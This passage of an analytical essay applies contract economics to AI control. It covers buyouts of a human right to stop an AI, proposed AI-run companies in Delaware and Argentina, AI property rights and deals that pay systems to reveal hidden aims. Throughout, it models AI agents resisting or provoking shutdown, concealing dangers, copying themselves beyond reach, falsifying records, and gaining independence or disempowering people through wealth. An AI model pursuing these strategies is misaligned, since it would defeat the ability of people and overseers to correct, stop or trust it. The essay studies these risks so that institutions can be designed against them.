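A price like that rewards the agent for being dangerous. A harmless project is worth 50 to the agent and a harmful one 650, so it gains by increasing the threatened harm, or by hiding the danger until people can prevent the harm only by paying. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the first contract sets the terms for bargaining over the next, and suggest designing an AI system's original reward with a later buyout in mind.

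Chicago's parking meters show how expensive it can be to buy back control of an asset. The city leased the meters to private investors for 75 years in return for $1.15 billion. According to City Bureau (2026), the investors had recovered that sum and another $530 million by 2023. When they decided to sell, the city would have needed about $3 billion to regain control, and it appears to have given up on doing so. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley-Led Group to Sell Chicago Parking Meters* (2026) reports that the investors agreed in May to sell the lease to another firm, Stonepeak, subject to the City Council's approval.

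The city also fought the operator over the lease terms for years. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago reaches $15M settlement with parking meter company* reports that the operator sought $322 million and settled for $15.5 million. Much of the $3 billion would have paid for the meters' future income, so a right to stop an AI system might cost less than ownership of its firm. But buying that right could be harder than buying back the meters would have been, because Chicago had a willing seller and no emergency.

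People who need to stop an AI system may have too little time or information to bargain for the right to do so. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only four days after Hugging Face stopped it, so for those four days Hugging Face would not have known whom to pay. If the harm threatens millions of people, they also have to agree on who pays, and each would rather leave it to the others. If people can buy the right back for 650 but the purchase succeeds only half the time, a dangerous project costs them 950 on average. With a 1% chance of danger, being able to buy the right back reduces their average loss only from 12.5 to 9.5.

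The system may also refuse to sell people the right to stop or correct it. Payment for its lost profit is enough only if it can still use the money afterward. A system that people switch off permanently cannot spend the money, and one that they retrain may no longer have the goals it was saving for. Unless the system can pass the money to another with the same aims, it may have no reason to sell at any price.

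## Proposals to let AI systems run companies or hold property

How much a proposal for AI-run companies would hand over to the AI depends on who receives the income, who makes the daily decisions, who bears the losses, and who can end the arrangement.

The most detailed plan is a draft bill in Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), drafted for the state's House of Representatives, would create the "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent manages for a single owner. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Argentina's government drafted rules for companies without human staff in its *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026). *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) goes furthest, arguing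 that AI systems should themselves be able to make contracts, own property and sue.

| Proposal | Who gets the income | Who decides day to day | Who bears losses | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AI company | Its single owner | An AI agent | The company, whose owner must keep up its capital | The owner, the state or a court |
| A-corp | Its human owners, on paper | AI managers | The company, and sometimes its owners | Presumably its owners |
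| Argentina's automated company | Its shareholders | AI systems | The company, and shareholders up to what they put in | Its shareholders, or a court if its main business is criminal |
| AI systems with economic rights | The AI system | The AI system | The AI system, up to what it owns | Depends on whether people still own the system itself |

Only the last proposal openly makes the AI system a residual claimant. The Delaware and Argentine drafts would only let it manage a company. The A-corp is harder to classify, because people would own it but the argument for it relies on AI systems using its resources for their own ends.

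### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Chapter 81 of the Delaware draft calls the owner the "member" and gives the member all the profits. When the company closes, the member also gets whatever remains after it has paid its debts. Either the member or the AI agent may decide to pay out profits earlier, as long as the company keeps enough capital. The agent therefore cannot build up savings in the company against the member's wishes.

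The agent runs the business, and the company's operating agreement cannot change that. But the agreement binds the agent, which must also keep a signed record of every action. The member can read those records, close the company at any time, and change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The member needs to amend the agreement only if such a change would make the agreement's description of the agent wrong. The draft therefore gives the agent daily management but leaves the member most of the right to override the agent.

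The state would have its own power to stop the company. These companies could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial programme whose participants may ask for exemptions from particular state rules. Applicants must swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent. The official in charge can suspend a participant immediately and order its company dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it is breaking the law, departing from its approved purpose or harming the state's residents. The participant can appeal only to the committee that oversees the programme.

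The ground of harm to residents is broad enough to cover faults that nobody listed in advance. The sworn statement is weaker protection, because applicants have to describe their emergency measures but the draft does not require them to show that the measures work. An agent that had copied itself to another company's servers might survive an order that its owner had honestly sworn to carry out. The committee could add a requirement to demonstrate the measures.

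The draft is less clear about who bears losses. The company owes its own debts, and the member is not liable for them merely as its owner. Spotlight Delaware reports that John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, described this protection as the incentive to take part. But the member must add money whenever the company is no longer "adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce that duty. To be adequately capitalized, the company must, among other things, have assets that exceed its debts plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets.

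Suppose the minimum capital is $100,000, and a company with $150,000 in cash comes to owe $500,000 for an accident. The member is not liable for the $500,000 but would have to put in more than $450,000 to restore the company's capital. Read literally, the duty to add capital removes most of the member's protection from liability, and a court would have to reconcile the two rules. If the court upholds the protection, accident victims bear whatever the company cannot pay, as they do with other thinly funded companies. Enforcing the duty instead would give the member a strong reason to watch the agent.

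Supporters have described the agent's powers as broader than they are in the draft. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that the company can sue at the agent's direction. John Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Under the draft, however, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name. The difference could matter in a dispute over shutting down the agent, because an agent that could go to court would have a lawful way to delay the shutdown.

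The sandbox would last 30 months and each test at most 24, and the law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it. The legislature has not yet taken up the bill, and Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware in June that it would not do so until 2027. The bill would then need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the new kind of company permanent if the trial goes well. Delaware already gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees, so it would profit from having more of these companies while also holding the power to shut them down.

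### A-corps and the sorting of AI systems by their goals

Arbel and colleagues want to make it possible to tell which AI system did what. In their opening story, someone lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can work out which system made the decision, and some of the systems no longer exist. A fine could therefore fall on the wrong system, and it would not deter the one that made the decision.

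An A-corp would hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its human owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AI systems. The law would recognise an act as the company's only if it carried the certificate, so every valid act could be traced to an identifiable owner.

The certificate does not show which systems share a goal, but Arbel and colleagues expect competition for resources to settle that. An AI system needs money, energy and above all computing power to pursue any goal, and A-corps would own these resources. An A-corp's managers would therefore let only systems that share their goals spend its resources, and would keep checking on those systems. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose resources to subordinates with other goals and eventually run out of money. The surviving A-corps would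 pursue consistent goals and take care to avoid having to pay damages, since that would leave less money for those goals.

This reasoning only works if the managers benefit from what the company owns. Suppose that vetting a new subordinate costs the manager 2 and reduces the company's average loss from theft from 5 to 1. A manager that can use all the company's resources for its own goals saves 4, so it does the vetting. If the owners take three quarters of the money as profit, vetting saves the manager only 1, which is less than it costs, so the manager doesn't do it. The owners could order it to vet everyone, but they would then have to check that it had.

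An A-corp's sorting depends on people leaving its profits for the AI managers to spend instead of taking the money themselves. In an A-corp that sorted well, the AI managers would therefore in effect be the residual claimants, whoever the registered shareholders were.

Sorting also selects for consistent goals rather than good ones. A company whose managers all wanted more copies of themselves could be thrifty, well organised and careful to avoid lawsuits. But it would be hard to correct from inside, because its managers would be wary of any new system that people tried to place among them. Arbel and colleagues argue that such a company would at least respond to penalties, which is true only up to the amount it could pay.

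### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei has described a reform that goes further than his government's draft law. Futurism quotes him as writing that in the new non-human corporations "human shareholders may participate, but are not required". The draft law of May 28, 2026 defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a business, share its profits and bear its losses. One company can own another, so the immediate shareholder need not be human, but the draft does not let an AI system hold shares.

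The draft defines an "automated company" as any company that operates through AI agents or other autonomous software and needs no staff for its ordinary operations. It must include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and it is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause. The draft also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, in which software rules can determine how the company makes decisions and distributes profits. A DAO must have a human legal representative and be able to identify everyone who holds a stake in it. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) adds that the founder has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Under the draft, that liability ends once the company is registered and has taken over the debts.

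Unlike Delaware's rules, the articles on these companies do not require anyone to swear that they can terminate the agent. Inspectors would need a court order to examine parts of a DAO's software that were trade secrets. A DAO must dissolve if it permanently loses access to its software through no fault of its members, but dissolving the company would not stop the software from running.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to the plan in a Financial Times column titled "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents" (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*). He pointed out that such companies could presumably own assets, sue people and donate to political campaigns (The Irish Times, *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought*, 2026). He also warned that AI companies could become experts in legal loopholes and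 would be hard to deter (La Nación, 2026).

Milei's best reply, in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), is that a riskier activity makes it more important to have identifiable assets that a victim can claim. He also found a tension between two of Harari's claims: that nobody can send an AI to prison, and that an AI would do everything in its power to avoid bankruptcy, which for it would resemble death. If the second is true, Milei replied, bankruptcy should deter an AI, and AI firms may turn out more cautious than human ones.

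That reply works best for a company with plenty of money and a long future. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model, an agent that is nearly broke and short of time tends to gamble because it can lose so little. Milei relies on the fear of bankruptcy to keep AI companies honest, but an AI system that would do everything in its power to avoid bankruptcy would have the same reason to resist people who wanted to dissolve its company.

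Argentina's government has since retreated. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported on August 20 that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, had announced an amendment that would require a human or a legal entity to take responsibility for each automated company. The company's management would also have to include someone competent to control its systems. The bill was then still in a Senate committee. A competing bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, and its title includes the phrase "human responsibility".

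### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising it. An AI system in those states cannot own a shop in its own name, even if it runs the shop.

These laws have less effect on AI-run companies. A company is already a legal person, and a ban on treating its software as one does not obviously prevent the owners from letting the software make every decision. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recall Nay's 2023 argument that several states' laws allow a company to be run by an AI agent with no one in charge of it. Delaware corporations are an exception because their directors must be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note, but a limited liability company doesn't need a board.

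A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers. Even a ban this broad would determine only who has legal title to assets, not who controls a crypto wallet by holding its key.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that prohibiting AI-run businesses would drive them offshore, beyond the reach of any court. This is plausible for a business that sells software, but less so for a shop, which needs a lease, suppliers and a bank account where its customers live.

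### The case for letting AI systems own property

Delaware's officials want AI-run companies to be easier to hold to account. Salib and Goldstein are more worried about violence between people and AI systems, and their argument has five main premises:

1. Companies may succeed in building AI systems of human ability that make and carry out long-term plans by themselves.
2. By default, those systems will have goals that people do not want them to have.
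3. Under present law, each side does best to disable the other. People may switch off any AI system, so the system has little to lose by attacking, and people who know this have a reason to act first.
4. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damage, the two sides could gain from trading with each other over many years.
5. Each side would then lose more from a conflict than it could win.

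Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems a right not to be needlessly harmed, such as some animals have, would do little for human safety, because humans and AI systems would still have nothing to gain from each other.

To illustrate the argument, suppose two sides each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of nothing if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

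Now suppose that peace also brings each side future trade worth T. If T is more than 2, holding back becomes the better choice for a side that expects the other to hold back. A side that expects an attack should still attack. Let p be the chance, in one side's view, that the other will hold back. Holding back is better when

p(3 + T) > 5p + (1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 1/(T − 1).

| Value of future trade (T) | How likely the other side must be to hold back |
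|---|---|
| 2 | Certainty is not enough |
| 3 | More than 50% |
| 6 | More than 20% |
| 11 | More than 10% |

Economic rights therefore make peace possible in this game but don't guarantee it. The two sides need less trust in each other as their gains from trade increase.

The fourth premise conflicts with the override right. Income gives an AI system something to lose only if the system expects to keep it. If trade is worth 6 but people can take the money or switch off the system at any time, the system may expect to receive only a third of that value, or 2, and so gain nothing by holding back. To make the rights effective, people would have to give up part of their power over the system or commit to paying when they use that power.

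The fifth premise is also harder to defend for a very capable system. If a successful attack would bring it 10 instead of 5, it needs more than 7 from trade to prefer peace. Its gains from trade might be falling at the same time, as it learned to do for itself what it used to buy from people. A defender can reply that even someone who is better at everything gains from trade, because it frees their time for whatever they do best. The same holds for an AI system with limited computing power. But this shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, and taking their power stations and computers might be better still.

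With trade worth 6, the rights Salib and Goldstein propose therefore make a difference only for systems that would get between 3 and 9 from an attack. A system that would get less than 3 would keep the peace without the rights, as long as it expected people to do the same, and one that would get more than 9 would attack despite the trade. Nobody knows how long AI systems would stay within this range.

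*Consider granting AIs freedom* builds on Salib and Goldstein's paper and suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for and, in the long run, many of the rights of adult humans, including self-ownership. Self-ownership would go well beyond rights to property and contract. If a system owned a shop, people could still keep the legal right to retrain it, but a system that owned itself could refuse retraining. The essay concedes that granting rights in response to signs of misalignment looks risky.

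### Paying a system to reveal its aims

People could also give an AI system something to lose without giving it a firm. In 2025 Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed that developers make deals with early AI systems that may be hiding unwanted aims. For instance, a developer could pay a system to admit to such an aim or help people study it.

Suppose a system with a hidden aim sees a 5% chance of escaping human control and values escape at 1,000. Staying quiet is then worth 50 to it. Developers offer 80 for proof of the hidden aim. If the system thinks there is a 50% chance that they will pay, the offer is worth 40 and it stays quiet. If it thinks the chance is 80%, the offer is worth 64 and it accepts. Developers could therefore get more from making their promise believable than from raising the price. For example, they might give the money to an independent trustee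 in advance.

The deal could be cheap for people. If 2% of systems had such an aim, paying each of them 80 would cost 1.60 per system, averaged across all systems. If an escape did 12,500 worth of harm, the average loss without the deal would be 12.50 per system.

Developers would need to limit payment to evidence they could check, because a harmless system that liked money could falsely claim to have a hidden aim. The system would also have to care about a payment that arrived after developers had corrected or retired it. A trustee could spend the money on the system's original aim, if pursuing that aim on a small scale was harmless. A system that wanted a little extra computing might accept such a deal, but one that wanted most of the world's computing would cost far more to satisfy.

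A deal of this kind gives the AI system a fixed claim, like a reward for information. The system receives no share of later profits and no right to make decisions, and people can still stop it. The deal therefore motivates ordinary work much less than a residual claim would, but it can address the hidden aims that make a residual claim dangerous.

### How economic rights could lead to disempowerment

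Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, opposes legal rights for AI systems. Red Hot Cyber's *The Dark Side of AI Rights* (2026) reports his concern that rights could leave people unable to control systems that already behave as if they were trying to protect themselves. In *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre argue that such rights would lead step by step to human disempowerment.

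Ordinary property law would let an AI system gain independence in steps. Savings already give it some independence, and legal rights would add to it. The system could openly buy computing power to run more copies of itself, each of which could also earn and own property. If it could sue, it could ask the courts to protect its property from the people who made it. If it had the same rights as a company, it could also fund political campaigns, as Harari warned. Elected representatives may then depend on AI donors by the time people want to withdraw these rights.

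This process doesn't require anyone to break a law or cheat, and its speed depends on how fast each side's wealth grows. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and people's wealth grows by 3% a year. AI wealth would overtake human wealth after about 70 years if it grew by 10% a year, or after about 30 years if it grew by 20%.

People could interrupt the chain by taxing AI wealth, forbidding AI systems to make political donations, or limiting how much computing power each system may own. The best reply on Salib and Goldstein's side is that capable systems will exist even if people refuse them economic rights. A system that can earn money secretly will do so without paying tax or answering to a court, and it will have nothing to lose if people discover it. If people cannot keep such systems under control, they may be safer if the systems have property to lose.

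Their critics can reply that this assumes people have already lost control. While people can still stop AI systems, giving those systems wealth makes stopping them harder and may bring about the loss of control that the rights were meant to make safe. Taxes and limits on ownership also work only while people can enforce them, and enforcement becomes harder as the owners grow richer. But the critics' position requires governments and companies to keep control of AI systems for as long as those systems exist, and to forgo the profits they could make by relaxing it.

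The two sides would probably disagree less about an experiment that people could reverse. Delaware's draft lets the legislature amend or repeal the rules for existing AI companies as well as new ones, and it expires by default. Ownership by an AI system would be harder to undo. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, so if courts extended that protection to AI owners, the public might have to pay them to take back property it had let them earn.

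## Contracts that share income but keep the human right to stop

An AI agent can have a strong reason to work well without owning the firm. In the project that earns either 200 or nothing, an agent that receives 80% of the income produces a surplus of 48, or 96% of the first-best. With 90% of the income, it produces 49.5, or 99%. People could keep the remaining 10%, the title and the override right, and the two sides together would lose only 0.5 per project.

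The loss is small because it depends on the square of the share that people keep. An agent with share a chooses effort 10a, and the surplus falls short of the first-best by

50(1 − a)².

Keeping a tenth therefore costs 0.5, keeping a fifth costs 2, and keeping half costs 12.5. The same pattern appears wherever an agent can adjust its effort gradually, because a smooth curve is nearly flat at its peak.

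Occasional use of the override can reduce the surplus just as little. If people take over one project in ten, for reasons unrelated to the agent's effort, and collect any income themselves, the surplus is again 49.5, as it was for the agent whose account people might freeze. If people instead scrapped those projects after the agent had done the work, the surplus would fall to 40.5. Effort 9 would then be the best choice, because a project that people may scrap is worth less work. The stops themselves would reduce the surplus by 9.5, from 50 to 40.5, and people can weigh that loss against the harm the stops prevent.

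These figures are the best reason to doubt that good incentives require people to give up control. A sale gains 12.5 over the bonus contract but only 0.5 over a contract that gives the agent nine tenths of the income. If the override might prevent harm worth 300, a sale that ends the override is better than the income-sharing contract only when the chance of that harm is below about 0.17%, compared with 4.2% when the alternative is the bonus contract.

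### When the losses stop being small

The argument holds only if the agent can pay for its share. Nine tenths of the income is worth 40.5 to the agent after the cost of its effort, so an agent with savings would pay up to that much. People would also collect 9 on average from their tenth, for a total of up to 49.5. If the agent had no money, they would receive only the 9.

| Agent's share | Surplus | People's income if the agent pays full price | People's income if the agent has no money |
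|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 48 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

People who care about their own income would offer a penniless agent a half share and lose a quarter of the possible surplus. The Ugandan farming experiment produced a similar conflict, with the larger share raising tenants' income by 140% but cutting their landlord's by 20%, according to Bocconi University. In the running example, the same change in shares would cut the person's income by 25%. Selim Gulesci, one of the researchers, concluded that only policy-makers could sponsor such a change, perhaps while compensating the landlords.

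Takeovers also reduce the surplus more when they are linked to success. Suppose each unit of effort raises the chance of a takeover by two percentage points, perhaps because people worry more about an AI system that is doing well. The agent then chooses an effort of about 7.1 and loses the income about 14% of the time. These takeovers reduce the surplus by about 4, compared with 1 for random takeovers at the same rate, because the agent works less to make them less likely.

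Large one-off investments respond less smoothly than effort does to changes in the agent's share of income. If an agent can spend 85 on new equipment that will bring in 100, it will invest with a 90% share, because it gets back 90. With an 80% share it gets back only 80, so it doesn't invest, and the whole gain of 15 is lost. People could prevent this by paying a fifth of the cost as well as taking a fifth of the income, but they would need to check that the agent had bought the equipment for the firm.

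Evidence from Chinese farmland is divided on how much occasional takeovers harm investment. Village leaders there have regularly moved plots between households, partly to keep landholdings equal. Jacoby, Li and Rozelle found in *Hazards of Expropriation* that farmers in the northeast used significantly less organic fertiliser, which improves the soil for years, on plots they were more likely to lose. Yet they estimated that guaranteeing tenure would raise efficiency only minimally. Leight (2013) found in *Reallocating wealth?* that a higher chance of losing a plot reduced farm inputs and production by about one standard deviation, and judged the losses from insecure tenure to be large. Jacoby and colleagues studied one input in one region, so their result may miss other losses. An AI running a shop could probably tolerate a small risk of closure in its daily work, but the same risk might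 deter it from refitting the premises.

### Leases, caps and escrow

A fixed-term lease gives the agent all the income for a period, after which the firm returns to its human owners. The agent's daily incentives are as strong as a buyer's, but it has less reason to look after what it will have to give back. Suppose a repair to the firm's building costs 30 and adds 10 a year to income for five years. An agent with five years left on the lease will pay for it, while one with two years left would recover only 20, so it would let the building decay. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that strong rewards for output encourage an agent to overuse an asset somebody else owns and neglect its upkeep. The owners could pay for improvements when the lease ends, but Holmstrom and Milgrom note that assets are hard to value.

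A lease also makes people wait until the term ends, so it needs a separate right to stop the agent in an emergency. Even the end date is a weak check if the agent can take its savings, staff and customers to a business of its own.

A cap lets the agent keep income only up to a limit. In the running project, a cap of 160 on each success works exactly like an 80% share. Where more results are possible, a cap also changes which risks the agent takes. For example, an agent might have to choose between a 50% chance of earning 200 and a 15% chance of earning 1,000. The first plan earns 100 on average and the second earns 150. But an agent that can keep at most 200 would average 100 from the first plan and only 30 from the second, so it prefers the first. That choice lowers the two sides' combined income by 50 on average, and people receive nothing instead of an average of 120. They may still accept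 the cap because an agent with limited losses would otherwise be tempted to gamble.

The cap slows the growth of the agent's wealth but gives people no new power over the agent. Once the agent reaches the cap, it has no reason to earn more that period and may delay sales until the next one. It could also split its business among several companies, each with its own cap.

Escrow keeps the agent's earnings with a third party until the agent has met agreed conditions. Holmström praises a 2012 model by Alex Edmans and colleagues in which a chief executive's pay goes into such an account, whose mix of debt and shares changes as information about the company arrives. Escrow gives an AI agent something to lose, but until the money is released, the agent can't use it to hire lawyers or rent servers. In an earlier example, a buyer with wealth of 100 would not spend 20 to remove a 10% chance of causing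 much greater harm. With 210 in escrow, it would stand to lose 21 on average, so it would spend the 20.

The agent would have to earn the 210 first, and it would then have a reason to conceal any harm until the release date. People might also invent excuses to keep the money. An independent trustee could make their promise more believable, but the trustee would still need reliable evidence of what the agent had done.

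People could instead release the money immediately but let the agent spend it only on approved uses. If the restrictions made each dollar worth 60 cents to the agent, it would choose effort 6 and the surplus would be at most 42. An agent with an unwanted aim would lose even more of its incentive and would have reason to disguise its spending, for instance by describing computing for its own use as sales forecasting.

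### Paying the agent when people stop it

A late stop costs the project's buyer an average of 100, so people might promise to cover that loss to remove the buyer's motive to resist. Soares and colleagues found that too small a payment makes an agent resist a stop, and too large a payment makes it provoke one. Thorstad describes a theorem in which the philosopher Elliott Thornley derives a similar conclusion from six assumptions about how an agent chooses.

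People may also know too little to set the right payment. Suppose they promise to pay the agent 100 if they stop it after it has done the work, but the agent learns the project's result before they do. If the project has succeeded, a stop costs the agent 200 and pays it 100, so it resists. If the project has failed, a stop costs it nothing and pays it 100, so it tries to provoke one. Reducing the payment to 50 halves the agent's gain from a stop after a failure but raises its net loss from a stop after a success from 100 to 150.

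People could refuse to pay an agent for a stop that its own misconduct made necessary. The agent would then have less reason to misbehave to collect the payment. But an agent that had already misbehaved would lose everything in a stop, so it would have the strongest reason to resist when people most needed to intervene.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines compensation for an AI system whose designers may have made a mistake. The system has a 90% chance of having the right goal and a 10% chance of having a goal with a sign error that could lead to a large loss. It must obey its shutdown button but can find a way to avoid the situation in which the button works. If shutting down brings a large reward, even the system with the right goal shuts itself down and produces nothing.

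Carey also tries compensating the system with exactly what it would have earned after reaching the button. This works if avoiding the button leaves the system slightly worse off. If avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts from the button itself, the faulty system avoids it again. Designers could adjust the compensation to make the system indifferent to avoidance too, but then nothing determines what it will do. If they told it to follow people's wishes whenever it was indifferent, it would defer in every situation where it might be shut down, which defeats the purpose of delegating the work.

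Even perfect compensation distorts investment because, as *Human Control* (2023) explains, a compensated agent acts as if nobody could tell it to shut down. Suppose the agent can spend 95 on a shop that will bring in 100 unless people close it, and there is a 10% chance that they will. The shop brings in only 90 on average, so it isn't worth building. The agent builds it anyway, because it receives 100 even if the shop is closed.

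An alternative is to shape what the system prefers when someone asks it to stop. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but that preference changes when its owner gives the order. An AI system with similar preferences would need no compensation for stopping, but it would have to value obeying the order above all the income it would lose.

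### Control that depends on results

In Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's 1992 model, control passes between an entrepreneur and an investor depending on events. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) explains the model with a project that someone must decide whether to close. The entrepreneur gets a tenth of the project's money, plus personal satisfaction worth $100 if the project continues. The investor gets the rest of the money and cares only about that.

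| Money lost by continuing | Better for the two together | Entrepreneur's choice | Investor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Close | Continue | Close |
| $80 | Continue | Continue | Close |

Neither party makes the right choice in both cases. If a sign such as low earnings can identify the first case, the contract should give the investor control then and leave the entrepreneur in control otherwise. Ordinary debt works similarly, since lenders gain power over a company when it fails to pay them. The entrepreneur could offer to buy the right to continue, but may not have the money.

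This arrangement would let a successful AI manager work with little interference and put people in charge when the business struggled. But Hart counts the entrepreneur's satisfaction as a real benefit. If an AI system's private benefit came from an aim that nobody intended, people might give it no weight, and closing the project would then be right in both cases. An investor who looks only at money would also keep a profitable business open while it harmed the neighbours, so the public could not rely on investors to use the override for its protection.

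A bigger problem is that an AI system may be most dangerous when it is most successful. Hart notes that the model would also allow investors to take over after good results, for instance because a growing company needed a different kind of manager. The venture contracts described earlier do the opposite. Hart suggests that founders would have little reason to succeed if success led to their replacement, and might manipulate the accounts to make good results look bad. An AI manager would have the same incentives. People could avoid this by giving the agent more authority over daily decisions after good results, while keeping the right to override it whatever the results.

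Bolton (2014) recalls in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* that the original version of the model relied on the entrepreneur being more optimistic than the investor. The entrepreneur kept control in the situations where they disagreed most. If an AI system took the entrepreneur's place and underestimated a danger, this arrangement would leave people without control just when they were most worried.

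Bolton also considers the published model too abstract to be a practical tool, partly because its notion of private benefits is vague. A comment with the same title as the original article, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that the article's main result on contingent control holds only under an additional condition. The model therefore supports the general idea of dividing control by circumstances better than it supports any particular rule.

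### Weak pay and firm rules

All these designs try to preserve as much of the buyer's incentive as possible. Employees usually work without that incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner could pay a bonus for finishing on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. An hour spent on speed is as tiring as an hour spent on care, so a bonus would draw all the contractor's attention to speed. If the job is worthless without care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The contractor then has no reason to favour speed and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

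This result assumes that people do some work willingly, without extra pay for each hour. This may be even more true of AI systems, because developers can train them to work and they have no obvious need for rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that making the agent the residual claimant does not work if nobody can observe the principal's benefit well enough to transfer it. A shop's profit is fairly easy to transfer, but its owner may also want honest advertising and safe products, whose value may never appear in the accounts.

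In Holmström's simple example of a bad measure, the measure adds together an agent's two activities, but only the first has any value to the principal. The second could be manipulation, as when the agent in the earlier example inflated its reported revenue. In that example, manipulation was as easy as real work, and a full share left no surplus. A half share left a surplus of 25, the most that any share can produce. Audits and rules can increase the surplus by making manipulation harder.

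| Cost of manipulation compared with real work | Best share | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 25 |
| Four times as high | 80% | 40 |
| Nine times as high | 90% | 45 |
| Too high to be possible | 100% | 50 |

Strong incentive pay calls for more rules here, even though it made the ban on private activities at home unnecessary. This is because those activities had real value to the employee, whereas manipulation only moves money.

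Suppose people stop paying for the measure and instead give an AI system a fixed computing budget with instructions to do real work. The system no longer has a financial reason to manipulate the figures. If its training makes it put even 3 units of effort into the work, the surplus is 25.5, which is more than any performance pay can achieve when manipulation is easy. The system might still inflate the figures if its developer rewarded it for high scores during training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers may sometimes need to leave an easily measured result out of the reward.

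The fake accounts at Wells Fargo show that tying pay closely to results can also weaken control. The bank measured its branch managers' performance daily and kept raising their sales goals. Its executives had the authority to stop the fraud at any time, but the inflated sales figures made the branches look successful. Thousands of employees and the chief executive eventually resigned or lost their jobs. Holmström thinks the damage to the bank's reputation cost it far more than the penalties. People who supervise an AI agent may similarly depend on records that its pay gives it a reason to falsify.

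Fast-food chains use both strong and weak incentives for almost the same job. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees, who run their own stores, pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically receive no explicit incentive pay. If an 80% or 90% share were as harmless as it is in the running example, chains might offer one to their own managers. Their explanation is that a manager who gained from current sales but not from the store's future value would neglect that value. When someone else owns the business, a large share of income can do more damage than no share.

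People could also divide the work so that strong incentives apply only to the parts they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should have strong incentives and do the tasks that are easy to measure, while another should have weak incentives and do the rest. This may be easier with AI systems, because a firm can run several without hiring several people. One system could earn a bonus for reducing electricity bills, with no authority over anything else, while another handled customers' complaints on a fixed budget. The division would fail if the first system could save money in ways that made the second one's job harder, for example by switching off the refrigerators at night.

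Employees also work to impress the people who decide on their promotion. Holmström thinks this motive can be strong enough to make financial incentives unnecessary, though it can also lead employees to waste time pleasing their superiors. People could similarly give an AI system with a good record more responsibility, which they could later withdraw. But this would motivate the system only if it wanted more responsibility, and people would have to find out why it did.
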